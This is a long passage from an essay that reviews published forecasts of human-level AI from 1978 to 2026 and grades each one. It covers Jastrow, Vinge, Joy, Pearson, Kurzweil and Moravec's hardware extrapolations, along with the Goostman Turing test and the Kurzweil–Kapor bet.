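After *Life* printed its forecast of three to eight years, dates for human-level AI almost disappeared from the press for two decades, and even the researchers who had once made the boldest predictions stopped naming years. In a collection of published predictions, Muehlhauser found only three made between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. All three used hardware extrapolation, which estimates the brain's computing power and projects when computers will reach it. The collection is incomplete and lacks a prominent prediction that *Time* ran in 1978.

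Failed early predictions had made AI researchers more cautious. In 1977 a journalist quoted John McCarthy as saying that the field needed conceptual breakthroughs, or "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", and that these would take "five to 500 years", a range so wide that the prediction could hardly turn out wrong. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, Moravec (1978) conceded that computers were "still much stupider than people in most areas", despite great effort. By 1982 Minsky was calling AI one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on, according to American Heritage. The computer designer Danny Hillis remembered finding MIT's AI laboratory in "explosive growth" when he arrived as a freshman in 1974. By the time he joined as a graduate student a few years later, the simple demonstrations had not led to anything more advanced.

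Most of the predicted dates that newspapers and magazines printed from then on came from people outside AI research: an astronomer, a novelist, a software engineer, a telephone company's futurist and a maker of electric cars.

### An astronomer in Time, 1978

Robert Jastrow, who directed NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, predicted in the *Time* essay *Toward an Intelligence Beyond Man's* that in the 1990s the compactness and reasoning power of silicon intelligence would "begin to match that of the human brain". He added that by then "ultra-intelligent machines" would be working with the best human minds on all the serious problems of the day.

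Jastrow based his prediction on a tenfold increase in computer power every eight years since 1946, or a doubling about every 2.4 years. At that rate, computers would become about 316 times as powerful (10^(20/8)) over the twenty years to 1998. But he gave no figure for the brain's computing power, so the growth rate could not show when computers would match it. He also assumed that better hardware would bring the ability to reason, although the programs of 1978 reasoned poorly for reasons that faster machines would not fix.

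The prediction was for the end of 1999, when the best-known achievement of machine intelligence was a chess computer. The "reasoning power" part was "met late" if solving hard mathematical problems is enough, and "failed" if the machine must reason reliably about everyday work. The stronger claim about all the serious problems of the day failed. Jastrow did describe well how humans and machines would work together. Alpöge and Claude's work on the Riemann proof comes close to the combination of "brute reasoning power and human intuition" that he expected.

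In the same essay, Jastrow also expected a reply from another civilization in 15 or 20 years, since television signals had already passed about fifty stars. No reply had come by 1998.

*Time* printed no disagreement with Jastrow's date. The essay cites only one other person, John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, who expected people and computers to depend on each other permanently, whereas Jastrow thought the partnership would be short. When Jastrow later developed the idea in a book, a reviewer in *The New York Review of Books* objected that his history of life reflected his "hopes and theology" and ignored the constraints that biologists recognize.

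### What the boom of the 1980s promised

Funding for AI returned around 1980, but for a much narrower product, the expert system, which applies hand-written rules taken from specialists in one field. The first commercial success, R1, could only help Digital Equipment Corporation configure customers' computer orders, but by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

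Garvey connects the boom to the broken promises of the 1960s. ARPA had cut its funding, and another promise of thinking machines would not have restored it. Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Herbert Simon, therefore proposed programs with the skills of particular professions, and he promoted them by presenting Japan's Fifth Generation project as a threat. Japan announced the project in 1981 as a ten-year, $500 million program to develop new computers and AI software. Feigenbaum praised it in a keynote speech in Tokyo, then toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn about it.

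In their 1983 book, Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck wrote that Japan might become the dominant industrial power and leave the United States "the first great postindustrial agrarian society". Within months, the U.S. government and American companies responded with large programs of their own. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the chatbot ELIZA, pointed out in a review that Simon and Newell had claimed nearly the same abilities for machines in 1958. According to Garvey, the Japanese plan included no commercial products.

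*Fortune* ran two articles on the subject by the same writer, and Muehlhauser quotes both at length. The 1982 article opened by ranking genuine machine intelligence "in importance with the Industrial Revolution" and asking whether researchers were "on the threshold of a breakthrough". Most of the rest described the difficulty of getting even simple, narrow programs to work. The writer warned against the "first-step fallacy", the belief that a simple program that works is the beginning of an intelligent one. Patrick Winston of MIT feared that a fad would raise romantic expectations and end in disappointment, as had happened before. The writer concluded that computer thought would need several breakthroughs and many more years to rise "above the idiot level". Muehlhauser guesses that the opening was an unsupported hook, and the rest of the article is consistent with that.

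The 1984 article opened by describing "the biggest technology craze since genetic engineering", then argued that even the narrow claims were exaggerated. Minsky and Roger Schank, another AI researcher, said that expert systems used twenty-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical. The writer thought the systems had less of what people usually call intelligence than the code-breaking programs of the Second World War, which could at least pick out patterns. A diagnostic system better than any doctor was "years and years away". Neither article gave a date for human-level AI.

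Researchers were worried too. In 1984 Drew McDermott opened a panel of senior colleagues by asking them to discipline themselves and educate the public to prevent an "AI Winter", which is where the phrase comes from. An AI winter followed anyway, and by 1989, according to American Heritage, the Pentagon had dropped its project for a truck that could drive itself around a battlefield.

### Vinge's window, 2005 to 2030

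Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, predicted in a January 1983 column in the science magazine *Omni* that "we will soon create intelligences greater than our own". He compared the event to the center of a black hole, beyond which nobody can see, and called it a singularity. The column is the earliest example of the word in this sense in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction. Vinge gave no date, but he remarked that a story set more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to keep its world intelligible, so he presumably expected the singularity within a hundred years.

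Vinge (1993) wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity*: "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence." He presented the essay at a NASA-sponsored symposium, and the magazine *Whole Earth Review* printed a slightly changed version that winter.

Vinge's prediction comes due in 2030. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been saying "thirty years" for thirty years, so Vinge avoided the same ambiguity by naming the years: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." *Deep Dive* (2023), an essay on the forum LessWrong, instead counts thirty years from 1993 and gives 2023. "I'll be surprised" is also a milder commitment than the "will" in the line people usually quote, which comes from his abstract.

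Vinge based his window mainly on hardware. He reported on a 1992 workshop at Thinking Machines, the supercomputer company Hillis co-founded. Most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032, which is almost the same as Vinge's window. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, which could put the gap at a factor of ten billion. The forecast therefore depended on how much neurons compute. At Jastrow's rate of growth, the smaller gap would close in 24 years, around 2016, and the larger in 80 years, around 2072.

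Vinge took critics of machine minds seriously, and named the philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose among them. He wrote that if there was to be no singularity, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design of increasingly complex chips. The speed of single processors did stall around 2005, but total computing power kept growing as engineers ran many processors in parallel.

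Vinge's target was greater-than-human intelligence, a higher bar than most earlier predictions had set. The four yardsticks give these results:

- **Conversation:** met on time, in 2025, though passing for human is an odd kind of superhuman intelligence.
- **Hard intellectual problems:** met on time, with the Riemann proof of 2026.
- **Any paid mental work:** not yet due, with four years left.
- **Physical work:** not yet due. Vinge did not ask for a body, so this one matters least.

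On the 2023 reading, the first two become "met late" and the others "failed".

Vinge's prediction also included a runaway in which superhuman intelligence would improve itself, with the "Post-Human era" beginning perhaps a month or two later, or a day or two. None of this has happened, so the overall verdict is "not yet due".

On one reading of the essay, the event Vinge predicted has also nearly occurred. He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that wake up, networks that wake up, people closely joined to computers, and improvements to human biology. He thought joining people to computers was probably much easier than building a mind from scratch, and guessed that a PhD with a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. A mathematician working with Claude fits this route better than anything available in 1993, but Vinge wanted a connection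 close enough to make the user superhuman, and a chat window is much less intimate than that.

Vinge gave a looser prediction in *Singular Visionary*, an interview for *Wired* (Kelly, 1995). He said that if his ideas were true, the singularity would happen "within 50 years", which moves the due year to 2045. He added that 50 years would probably also be long enough to find out why it couldn't happen.

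### Dates from Sun Microsystems and British Telecom

Bill Joy, a co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, wrote one of *Wired*'s best-known essays, *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). It is mainly about the dangers of self-replicating robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology. In the one sentence that gives a date, Joy wrote that advances in computing power "seem to make it possible by 2030" to build an intelligent robot. This is a very weak prediction, because if no such robot exists in 2030, Joy could still maintain that one was possible.

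Joy was an eminent engineer, but he acknowledged that he had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine. He based his date on a hardware forecast, which he had recently extended after a physicist convinced him that circuits made of single molecules were practical. He expected these circuits to be "enormously lucrative within this decade". They did not become so, and ordinary silicon kept improving without them.

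The essay reports two objections, neither of them about the predicted year. Searle, in a conversation with Joy and Ray Kurzweil, denied that robots could be conscious. Hillis told Joy that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. The press mainly reported that a leading technologist was worried. Markoff (2000) introduced Joy as an unlikely prophet pleading for restraint.

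In May 2005, Ian Pearson, the head of the futurology unit at the telephone company BT, told the *Observer* that it was possible to make a conscious computer "with superhuman levels of intelligence before 2020". An AFP wire story, *Death Could Be Averted By 'Downloaded Brains', British Futurologist Says* (2005), spread the prediction around the world. Pearson also expected rich people to be able to copy their minds into machines by 2050, and poor people by 2075 or 2080.

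Pearson based his prediction on Sony's PlayStation 3, which he said was 35 times as powerful as the previous model and one percent as powerful as a human brain. If every new console brought the same improvement, the next would reach 35 percent of a brain and the one after that about 12 brains. With six years between consoles, the second would arrive around 2018, before his deadline. Later consoles improved by far less than 35 times, and even one as powerful as 12 brains would still have needed a program to make it intelligent. The prediction failed at the end of 2019. AFP quoted only Pearson, and its story mentioned disagreement only through his remark that "not everyone agrees".

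### Kurzweil's fixed year and moving target

*Time* returned to the subject with a cover story on February 21, 2011. *2045* (Grossman, 2011) profiled Kurzweil, an inventor and entrepreneur who by then was the most prominent futurist writing about AI. According to the story, scientists would reverse-engineer the brain by the mid-2020s, computers would reach human-level intelligence by the end of that decade, and the singularity would come in 2045. The first prediction has failed, since nobody has reverse-engineered the brain. The other two are not yet due.

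*Time*'s full headline called 2045 the year man becomes immortal. *International Business Times* presented the same forecast as a catastrophe, under the headline "Human civilization to end by 2045?"

Grossman also reported that many people consider the singularity a fantasy and that serious critics doubt whether a computer can truly become intelligent. The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, still welcomed the story as "generally favorable" in *Time magazine cover article on the Singularity, Ray Kurzweil, AI and nanotechnology*. Sharper doubts appeared in magazines for scientists and engineers. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reported objections from neuroscientists and AI researchers that nobody had more than the faintest idea how to do what Kurzweil predicted. In Scientific American's *In the Year 9595*, the columnist asked David Ferrucci, who had led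 IBM's work on the quiz-playing computer Watson, whether Watson knew that it had won *Jeopardy!*, and Ferrucci said yes, "Because I told it that it won."

In *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, O'Keefe (2013) asked Kurzweil for *Fortune* when people could build a functioning artificial brain, and he answered that he had "consistently said 2029". *Time* and IEEE Spectrum gave the same year for different achievements. In *Time* it was human-level intelligence, and in IEEE Spectrum it was an AI that could pass as human, on which Kurzweil had a $20,000 bet with the software pioneer Mitchell Kapor.

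Kurzweil gave an interview to the *Observer*, the *Guardian*'s Sunday sister paper, in 2014, after joining Google as a director of engineering. The Week's *Get ready for Singularity* reported the interview as a forecast that computers would gain "consciousness" by 2029. The NZ Herald reported it that year as a forecast that they would "outsmart even the most intelligent humans".

These are separate predictions and will get different verdicts. Machines passed as human in five-minute tests in 2025, four years before the predicted date of 2029, although a bet can require a stricter test. They have outdone the best mathematicians on some famous problems, but they cannot yet do every job that an ordinary office worker can. There is no agreed test for consciousness, so the prediction about it will be as hard to judge in 2029 as it is now.

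### The Turing test announcement of June 2014

On June 7, 2014, sixty years after Turing's death, the University of Reading held a contest at the Royal Society in London with five chatbots and thirty judges. Each judge did five rounds of five minutes each, typing to a hidden person and a hidden program at the same time, for a total of 300 conversations. Ten of the judges, or 33 percent, took the chatbot Eugene Goostman for a human. The university announced that a "supercomputer" had passed the Turing test for the first time, and the BBC and the *Guardian* also reported it as a first.

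The organizers set the pass mark at more than 30 percent, a number they took from Turing's forecast for the year 2000. Goostman convinced ten of the thirty judges, and with nine it would have scored exactly 30 percent and failed. With so few judges, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 19 to 51 percent. The same chatbot had scored 29 percent, just below the mark, at a similar event in 2012.

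Goostman was also not clearly the first. At an event in India in 2011, the audience had rated the chatbot Cleverbot 59 percent human, though under a looser procedure. Goostman was a chatbot program, not a supercomputer.

The more serious objection was that judges could excuse bad grammar, ignorance and changes of subject because the program posed as a Ukrainian boy writing in a second language. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked an online version how many legs a camel has, and it answered, "Something between 2 and 4. Maybe, three?" When he asked whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger, it said it couldn't choose right then. A judge who asked such questions would have needed about a minute to identify it as a program.

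Goostman's 33 percent is modestly higher than the 23 percent ELIZA scored in Jones and Bergen's similar test, and far below GPT-4.5's 73 percent.

### Musk's deleted comment

In November 2014 Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, posted a comment on Edge.org, a website where scientists and writers discuss ideas. It soon disappeared, but news sites had copied it. Musk wrote that "something seriously dangerous happening is in the five year timeframe", and then "10 years at most". He said that he did not mean narrow AI, and that people without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind, the London AI company in which he had invested, had no idea how fast the field was moving.

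Musk's ten-year period ended in 2024. He had not named an event, and he was predicting a risk, which can exist without anything going wrong, so the verdict is "too vague to score". His comment appeared on Edge.org under a conversation in which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier called much of the talk about AI a myth.

| Year | Speaker | Outlet | Target | Due year | Confidence | Reasoning | Verdict |
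|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Jastrow, astronomer | *Time* | Silicon begins to match the brain's reasoning power | 1999 | will | Growth of computer power | met late or failed, by reading |
| 1978 | Jastrow | same | Ultra-intelligent machines at work on all serious problems | 1999 | will | same | failed |
| 1983 | Vinge, novelist and mathematician | *Omni* | Intelligences greater than human | none | will | none given | too vague |
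| 1993 | Vinge | NASA symposium, *Whole Earth Review* | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2030 | "I'll be surprised" otherwise | Hardware extrapolation | not yet due; met on time by two yardsticks |
| 1995 | Vinge | *Wired* | Singularity | 2045 | will, if his ideas are true | none given | not yet due |
| 2000 | Joy, engineer and executive | *Wired* | Intelligent robot | 2030 | "seem to make it possible" | Hardware extrapolation | not yet due |
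| 2005 | Pearson, corporate futurist | *Observer* | Conscious computer of superhuman intelligence | 2019 | possible | Hardware extrapolation | failed |
| 2011 | Kurzweil, inventor and futurist | *Time* | Brain reverse-engineered | 2025 | will | Exponential progress | failed |
| 2011 | Kurzweil | same | Human-level intelligence | 2029 | will | Hardware extrapolation | not yet due |
| 2011 | Kurzweil | same | Singularity | 2045 | "estimates" | same | not yet due |
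| 2013 | Kurzweil | *Fortune* | Functioning artificial brain | 2029 | "consistently said" | Exponential hardware and software | not yet due |
| 2014 | Kurzweil | *Observer*, as The Week reported it | Conscious computers | 2029 | will | Exponential progress | too vague |
| 2014 | Musk, businessman | Edge.org comment | Something seriously dangerous | 2024 | "10 years at most" | Access to DeepMind | too vague |

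## Popular books, 1979 to 2014

Vinge, Joy and Pearson all based their dates for human-level AI on the growth of computing power, but the press that reported those dates mostly left out the arithmetic. Readers who wanted to check it had to go to books. The roboticist Hans Moravec set out the calculation in 1988 and again in 1998, and in 1999 and 2005 Kurzweil published versions that assumed faster growth.

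### Books without a usable date

Several well-known books give no date for human-level AI. The only deadline in *The Fifth Generation* (1983), Feigenbaum and McCorduck's warning about Japan, is the Japanese project's ten-year schedule, which concerned industrial leadership, not when a machine would match a person. Japan's economy collapsed in the early 1990s, and American computer scientists called the project a failure. Garvey adds that many of them claimed to have known all along that the threat was empty, and that nobody judged the American and European counter-projects as strictly.

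People quote four other books mostly for their scenarios and broad eras: Christopher Evans's *The Mighty Micro* (1979), Kevin Warwick's *March of the Machines* (1997), Michio Kaku's *Visions* (1997) and Hugo de Garis's *The Artilect War* (2005). Warwick imagined machines ruling people in 2050, and de Garis imagined a war late in this century over whether to build godlike machines. These four get no verdict, because a story set in 2050 doesn't commit its author to human-level AI by 2050. James Barrat and Nick Bostrom, whose books came out in 2013 and 2014, relied mainly on surveys of researchers for their dates.

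### Moravec's arithmetic

In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (Moravec, 1998), Moravec recalls trying to make a robot see as a graduate student at Stanford in the 1970s. Each camera image had about a million points, and the laboratory's computer took seconds to go through them and hours to match the views from two eyes. Human vision does far more in a tenth of a second. Moravec's supervisor, John McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough and lacked only the right programs, but Moravec concluded that they were about a million times too slow.

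To estimate the gap, Moravec started with the retina, the part of the nervous system whose job engineers understood best. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) gives the details. The optic nerve has about a million fibers, and each one signals whether there is an edge or a movement in one patch of the image. The retina updates these signals about ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for one such detection, so matching the retina takes about 1,000,000 × 100 × 10, or a billion, instructions per second.

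Scaling up the same measurement of the retina to the whole brain can give anything from 1 to 100 trillion operations per second, depending on the method. For his 1988 book, Moravec scaled by the number of neurons and arrived at 10 trillion. In 1998 he scaled by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 trillion. The 1998 paper also puts the retina at 100 million neurons and the brain at 100 billion, a ratio of 1,000, which would give 1 trillion.

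Moravec then spent months in libraries working out how much computing a dollar had bought since about 1900, from clerks calculating by hand through mechanical calculators and vacuum tubes to silicon chips. By the 1998 version, his chart had 150 machines. Computing power for a given price had doubled about every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s.

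The date is the point at which the rising line of computing power crosses the flat line for the brain:

year = 1988 + *D* × log₂(*B* ÷ *C*)

*B* is the brain's operations per second, *C* is the number of operations per second that a chosen sum of money bought in 1988, and *D* is the doubling time in years. Suppose $10,000 bought a workstation doing 10 million operations per second, roughly the speed Moravec later gave for ordinary computers at the end of the 1980s. His figure for the brain was 10 trillion, so *B* ÷ *C* is a million, or about 20 doublings. At two years each, these take 40 years, which gives 2028.

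The table repeats the calculation for other brain estimates and doubling times. Its last row uses Kurzweil's much higher estimate from 1999.

| Brain's operations per second | Doubling every 24 months | Every 18 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 2021 | 2013 | 2005 |
| 10 trillion | 2028 | 2018 | 2008 |
| 100 trillion | 2035 | 2023 | 2011 |
| 20,000 trillion | 2050 | 2034 | 2019 |

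A tenfold error in the brain estimate changes the number of doublings needed by about 3.3 (log₂10). That moves the date by 6.6 years if computing power doubles every two years, or 3.3 years if it doubles annually. Even a large error in the brain estimate therefore has a fairly small effect on the date. The growth rate matters more. With a brain estimate of 10 trillion, shortening the doubling time from 24 months to 18 makes the date ten years earlier.

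Moravec tried to check his brain estimate against chess. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov, its specialized chips did the equivalent of 3 trillion instructions per second, about a thirtieth of the 100 trillion he allowed for a brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain was one-thirtieth efficient at chess, and counted the match as support for his estimate. But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, and a brain estimate ten times higher would have implied an efficiency of one three-hundredth, which sounds just as plausible.

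### What Moravec predicted for 2028

In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) predicted that machines would reach human equivalence within forty years. He also wrote that "robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years" (quoted in Kirkus Reviews). The deadlines for these predictions are 2028 and 2038.

Readers still disagree about whether the forty years in Moravec's 1988 forecast referred to intelligent machines or only to hardware powerful enough for them. In the book's passage about prices, he made predictions only about hardware. He expected $10 million supercomputers to reach 10 trillion operations per second by the end of 2009, and $1,000 personal computers to do so by 2030. But in the preface to his next book, he described the 1988 forecast as one of "humanlike performance" in $10,000 computers in forty years. He evidently thought that powerful enough hardware would lead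 to intelligent machines, and this is the assumption that most needs testing.

The book received some favorable reviews but was soon sidelined in the scientific debate, according to *La sorprendente predicción de Hans Moravec sobre la inteligencia artificial* (Handley, 2026).

Moravec had given earlier dates, and in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) he is unusually frank about how they changed. In 1974 he estimated the brain at a trillion operations per second and thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo program could wire together a million of the new microprocessors in about ten years. The science fiction magazine *Analog* published a version of this argument in 1978.

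| Written | Brain's operations per second | Computer he had in mind | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 to 1978 | 1 trillion | Crash program costing billions of dollars | 10 |
| End of the 1970s | 1 trillion | Multimillion-dollar supercomputer | 20 |
| 1988 | 10 trillion | $10,000 personal computer | 40 |
| 1998 | 100 trillion | $1,000 personal computer | 40 |

Moravec's predicted date moved later, as Good's did, but most of the delay came from his falling expectations of spending on AI. Between the first and last rows, his estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold, while the sum he expected anyone to spend fell more than a millionfold. He had stopped expecting first an Apollo program for AI and then an AI supercomputer.

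*Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998) traces the machines that AI researchers used, from $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s to $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations by the end of that decade. Because budgets fell as fast as prices, the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about a million instructions per second from 1960 to 1990, which Moravec considered barely enough for an insect. If he was right, the forecasters of the 1960s were extrapolating from a field whose computers would barely get faster for thirty years.

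In *Robot*, Moravec (1999) predicted human-level machines by 2040 and machines that surpass people by 2050. In his *Scientific American* article *Rise of the Robots*, he again gave 2040 as the date by which he expected a freely moving machine with a person's intellectual abilities. He also expected that by 2010 there would be person-sized robots with the mind of a lizard that could dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. No such robots were on sale in 2010.

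### The hardware came on time

Moravec's forecast assumed that computers would reach a certain speed at a certain price by a certain year, and that human-level AI would follow from that speed.

The first prediction has held up very well. In 2004 Moravec could point to a cluster of 1,100 Macintosh computers at Virginia Tech that cost about $6 million and ran at over 10 trillion operations per second, six years ahead of his deadline for supercomputers. Grace (2015), checking prices for the research project AI Impacts, found that a billion operations per second cost about $3, within a factor of three of the price on Moravec's curve. At that price, 10 trillion cost $30,000. Graphics cards were cheaper still, measured by peak speed. In 2017 Nvidia sold a $699 card that could do 11 trillion simple arithmetic operations per second, thirteen years before Moravec's date for a $1,000 computer.

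Moravec's higher figure from 1998 was also reached in the 2020s, as he had predicted. In January 2025 Nvidia released a $1,999 graphics card, close to $1,000 in 1998 dollars, with a peak of about 105 trillion operations per second. Computing power per dollar had doubled roughly every 17 months since 1997, when an ordinary personal computer managed about 100 million operations per second.

Moravec's hardware premise was right about speed but wrong about memory. He allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion connections, or 100 terabytes. The 2025 card has 32 gigabytes, about one three-thousandth as much. He had expected memory to keep pace with speed, as it had throughout the history of computing, but in cheap machines it has not.

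The second premise failed. By Moravec's 1988 estimate, the 2017 card had the computing power of a human brain, yet no computer that year, at any price, could hold an ordinary conversation. A forecaster who expected intelligence to arrive with the hardware would have been wrong by at least nine years, since machines still cannot do everything an office worker can. The hardware reached Moravec's target ahead of his 2028 deadline, which is still two years away.

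### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation leaves out algorithms. The transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, appeared in June 2017, three months after the $699 card went on sale. Before that, people had the computing power but didn't know the best way to use it.

A bigger omission is training. Moravec estimated the price of a computer that could run a mind, but left out the computation needed to produce one. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. One card doing 100 trillion per second would need more than 6,000 years for that. By the same estimate of the brain, a thirty-year-old person has performed only about 10²³ operations in a lifetime, so GPT-4 needed around 200 times as much computation as a person and still fell well short of human ability. Training also required a large part of the text that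 people have put online, which did not exist in 1988 and does not appear on Moravec's chart.

Moravec's critics usually give him too little credit for predicting how AI would be developed. In his 1998 paper, he expected learning to take over from hand-written programs as computers grew more powerful. He described factories where computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's would work through large training sets and then copy the result into many cheaper machines. AI companies now work in much this way. But he missed how copying would affect the date. Once a company can copy a trained system a million times, it pays to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training it. Moravec had asked, "Why tie up a rare twenty-million-dollar asset to develop one ersatz-human", and concluded that AI would have to wait for cheap computers, even though the factories he described would have spread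 the expense of training over many machines.

Moravec explained his error differently. In July 2026 he was 77 and had been out of the public eye for years. According to Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), he told an interviewer that he had expected advanced AI to consist of modules that people would program for particular functions. He had not foreseen that neural networks would develop their abilities from data or pass the Turing test so soon.

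The AI of the 2020s still gives considerable support to Moravec's side of his argument with McCarthy. McCarthy thought the field needed a few scientific breakthroughs, after which the computers of the 1970s would be enough. Instead, researchers made their largest gains by training fairly simple designs with far more computing power, and no program that could run on a 1970s mainframe comes close to today's systems. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2026) refers to Moravec's "vindication" in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*.

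That goes too far if it covers the whole forecast. The method has an excellent record as a lower limit, because nothing resembling human-level AI appeared before computers reached Moravec's speeds. It is much less useful for predicting the year of arrival, because the delay between sufficient hardware and a sufficient mind depends on discoveries and budgets that can't be predicted from trends in computing prices. The order of events was also wrong. *Robot* predicts four generations of machine, one per decade, with the minds of a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and finally a person. Machines instead learned to prove theorems before they could tidy a kitchen. Moravec might have expected this, because the observation that reasoning is easy for computers while a small child's perception and movement are hard is known as Moravec's paradox.

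### Kurzweil's steeper curve

In his first book on the subject, *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), Kurzweil predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test between 2020 and 2070. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he narrowed the date to 2029. By then, he wrote, people would have largely mastered the software of intelligence, and an ordinary personal computer would have the power of 1,000 human brains.

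Kurzweil based the single year on what he called the law of accelerating returns. Fisher and Severini (2025) explain in *Making AI Inevitable* that he accepts that any one technology grows quickly and then levels off in an S-shaped curve. But he argues that each technology builds on the previous one and has a steeper curve, so the whole succession keeps growing exponentially. Kurzweil, who answered "Not yet" when asked in a documentary whether God exists, applied the law to computers, the evolution of life and the history of the universe since the Big Bang, which has led critics to accuse him of preaching a religion.

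Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, tested the law by asking whether it would still have held if history had gone a little differently. A meteor could have delayed the evolution of life by millions of years, and a second, worse Black Death could have caused Europe to collapse before the Renaissance. A law that fixes the pace of everything would have to rule out such events, so they judged it almost certainly wrong. The law held up much better when applied to computing alone, because it is hard to think of a plausible accident that would have left industrial civilization standing for the past fifty years but stopped computers from improving exponentially.

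An accelerating curve had earlier misled the historian Henry Adams. Fisher and Severini point out that he derived a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904 from the growth of coal production. He extended it to human thought and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

Kurzweil's numbers have fared worse than Moravec's. He estimated the brain's computing power by counting its connections, whereas Moravec had compared it with working vision programs. Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's higher figure. He expected a $1,000 computer to match this by 2019, but the fastest consumer graphics cards at about that price then did 13 trillion operations per second, about 1/1,500 of what he predicted. He also predicted that a $1,000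 computer would have the power of 1,000 brains by 2029, which would require computing power per dollar to double about every three months from 2025 on.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil set the singularity at 2045. By then, he calculated, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, and the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005. Getting from 10¹⁴ in 2025 to 10²⁶ in 2045 takes 40 doublings in 20 years, or one every six months. At the 17-month pace of the past three decades, $1,000 would not buy that much until about 2080. The year 2045 has not arrived, but computing power per dollar is already growing more slowly than he projected.

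In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil still predicts human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. His claim in *Fortune* that he has "consistently said 2029" is true from 1999 onward, but not of his 1990 book. Volunteers who graded his 1999 predictions for 2009 gave them much lower marks than he did. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that people should trust his model of computing trends more than his judgment. His fixed dates fit that advice, since someone who updates on evidence would probably have moved 2029 at least once in 25 years.

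### The bet with Kapor

In 2002 Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet $20,000 on the website Long Bets over Kurzweil's 2029 prediction, with the winnings going to charity. Kapor bet that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. He argued that people have bodies and histories, and that a machine without them would give itself away when the conversation turned to lived experience. Kurzweil thought a machine could learn enough about human life by reading.

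The two agreed on a much stricter test than the five-minute one Turing had described. Three judges each interview one computer and three people, for two hours apiece. To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four by how human they seemed, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

The published evidence leans toward Kurzweil. In Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute games, GPT-5 did better than the real people it competed against. Judges in Segersven and Henttonen's much longer Finnish games were right only about half the time, so extra time alone does not seem to be enough to identify the machine. Kapor's best chance of winning lies in the choice of judges. Most of the people in these experiments made small talk, and someone who has prepared for two hours of questioning can test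 a machine's consistency and memory of the conversation much more thoroughly. But Kapor's original argument has weakened, because language models write convincingly about childhoods they never had.

### The 2029 date in 2026

In 2010, IEEE Spectrum reported objections from researchers who said nobody knew how to reverse-engineer the brain. They were right, but engineers built machines that pass as human without reverse-engineering it, and Kurzweil's date held up even though his method failed.

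In 2010, few AI researchers would have defended a date as early as Kurzweil's 2029, but that date is now at the early end of ordinary opinion. Sarma and colleagues reported in early 2026 that some credible forecasters, including the leaders of major AI companies, expected artificial general intelligence within one to four years, a range that includes 2029. Prediction markets and models based on computing power pointed to the 2030s. The median forecast in the survey of researchers was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous round.

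Moravec, whose date was one year earlier, counts as a supporter. Handley reports that when *New York* magazine asked Moravec whether he stood by his 1988 prediction, he said technology was advancing faster than expected and the turning point might come sooner than many people imagine.

The best-known critic of such dates is the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who in 2022 offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that AGI would not arrive by 2029. Marcus predicted that machines would still fail that year at three or more of five tasks: following a film, answering questions about a novel, cooking in an arbitrary kitchen, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description, and turning ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Musk did not take the bet, but its terms now look favorable to him. Machines can arguably convert the proofs already, and may soon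 manage the code, the novel and the film. Marcus's prediction about cooking looks the safest of the five. His newer argument, that AI does only a small share of a typical job reliably, is a better reason than his list to doubt that AGI will arrive by 2029.

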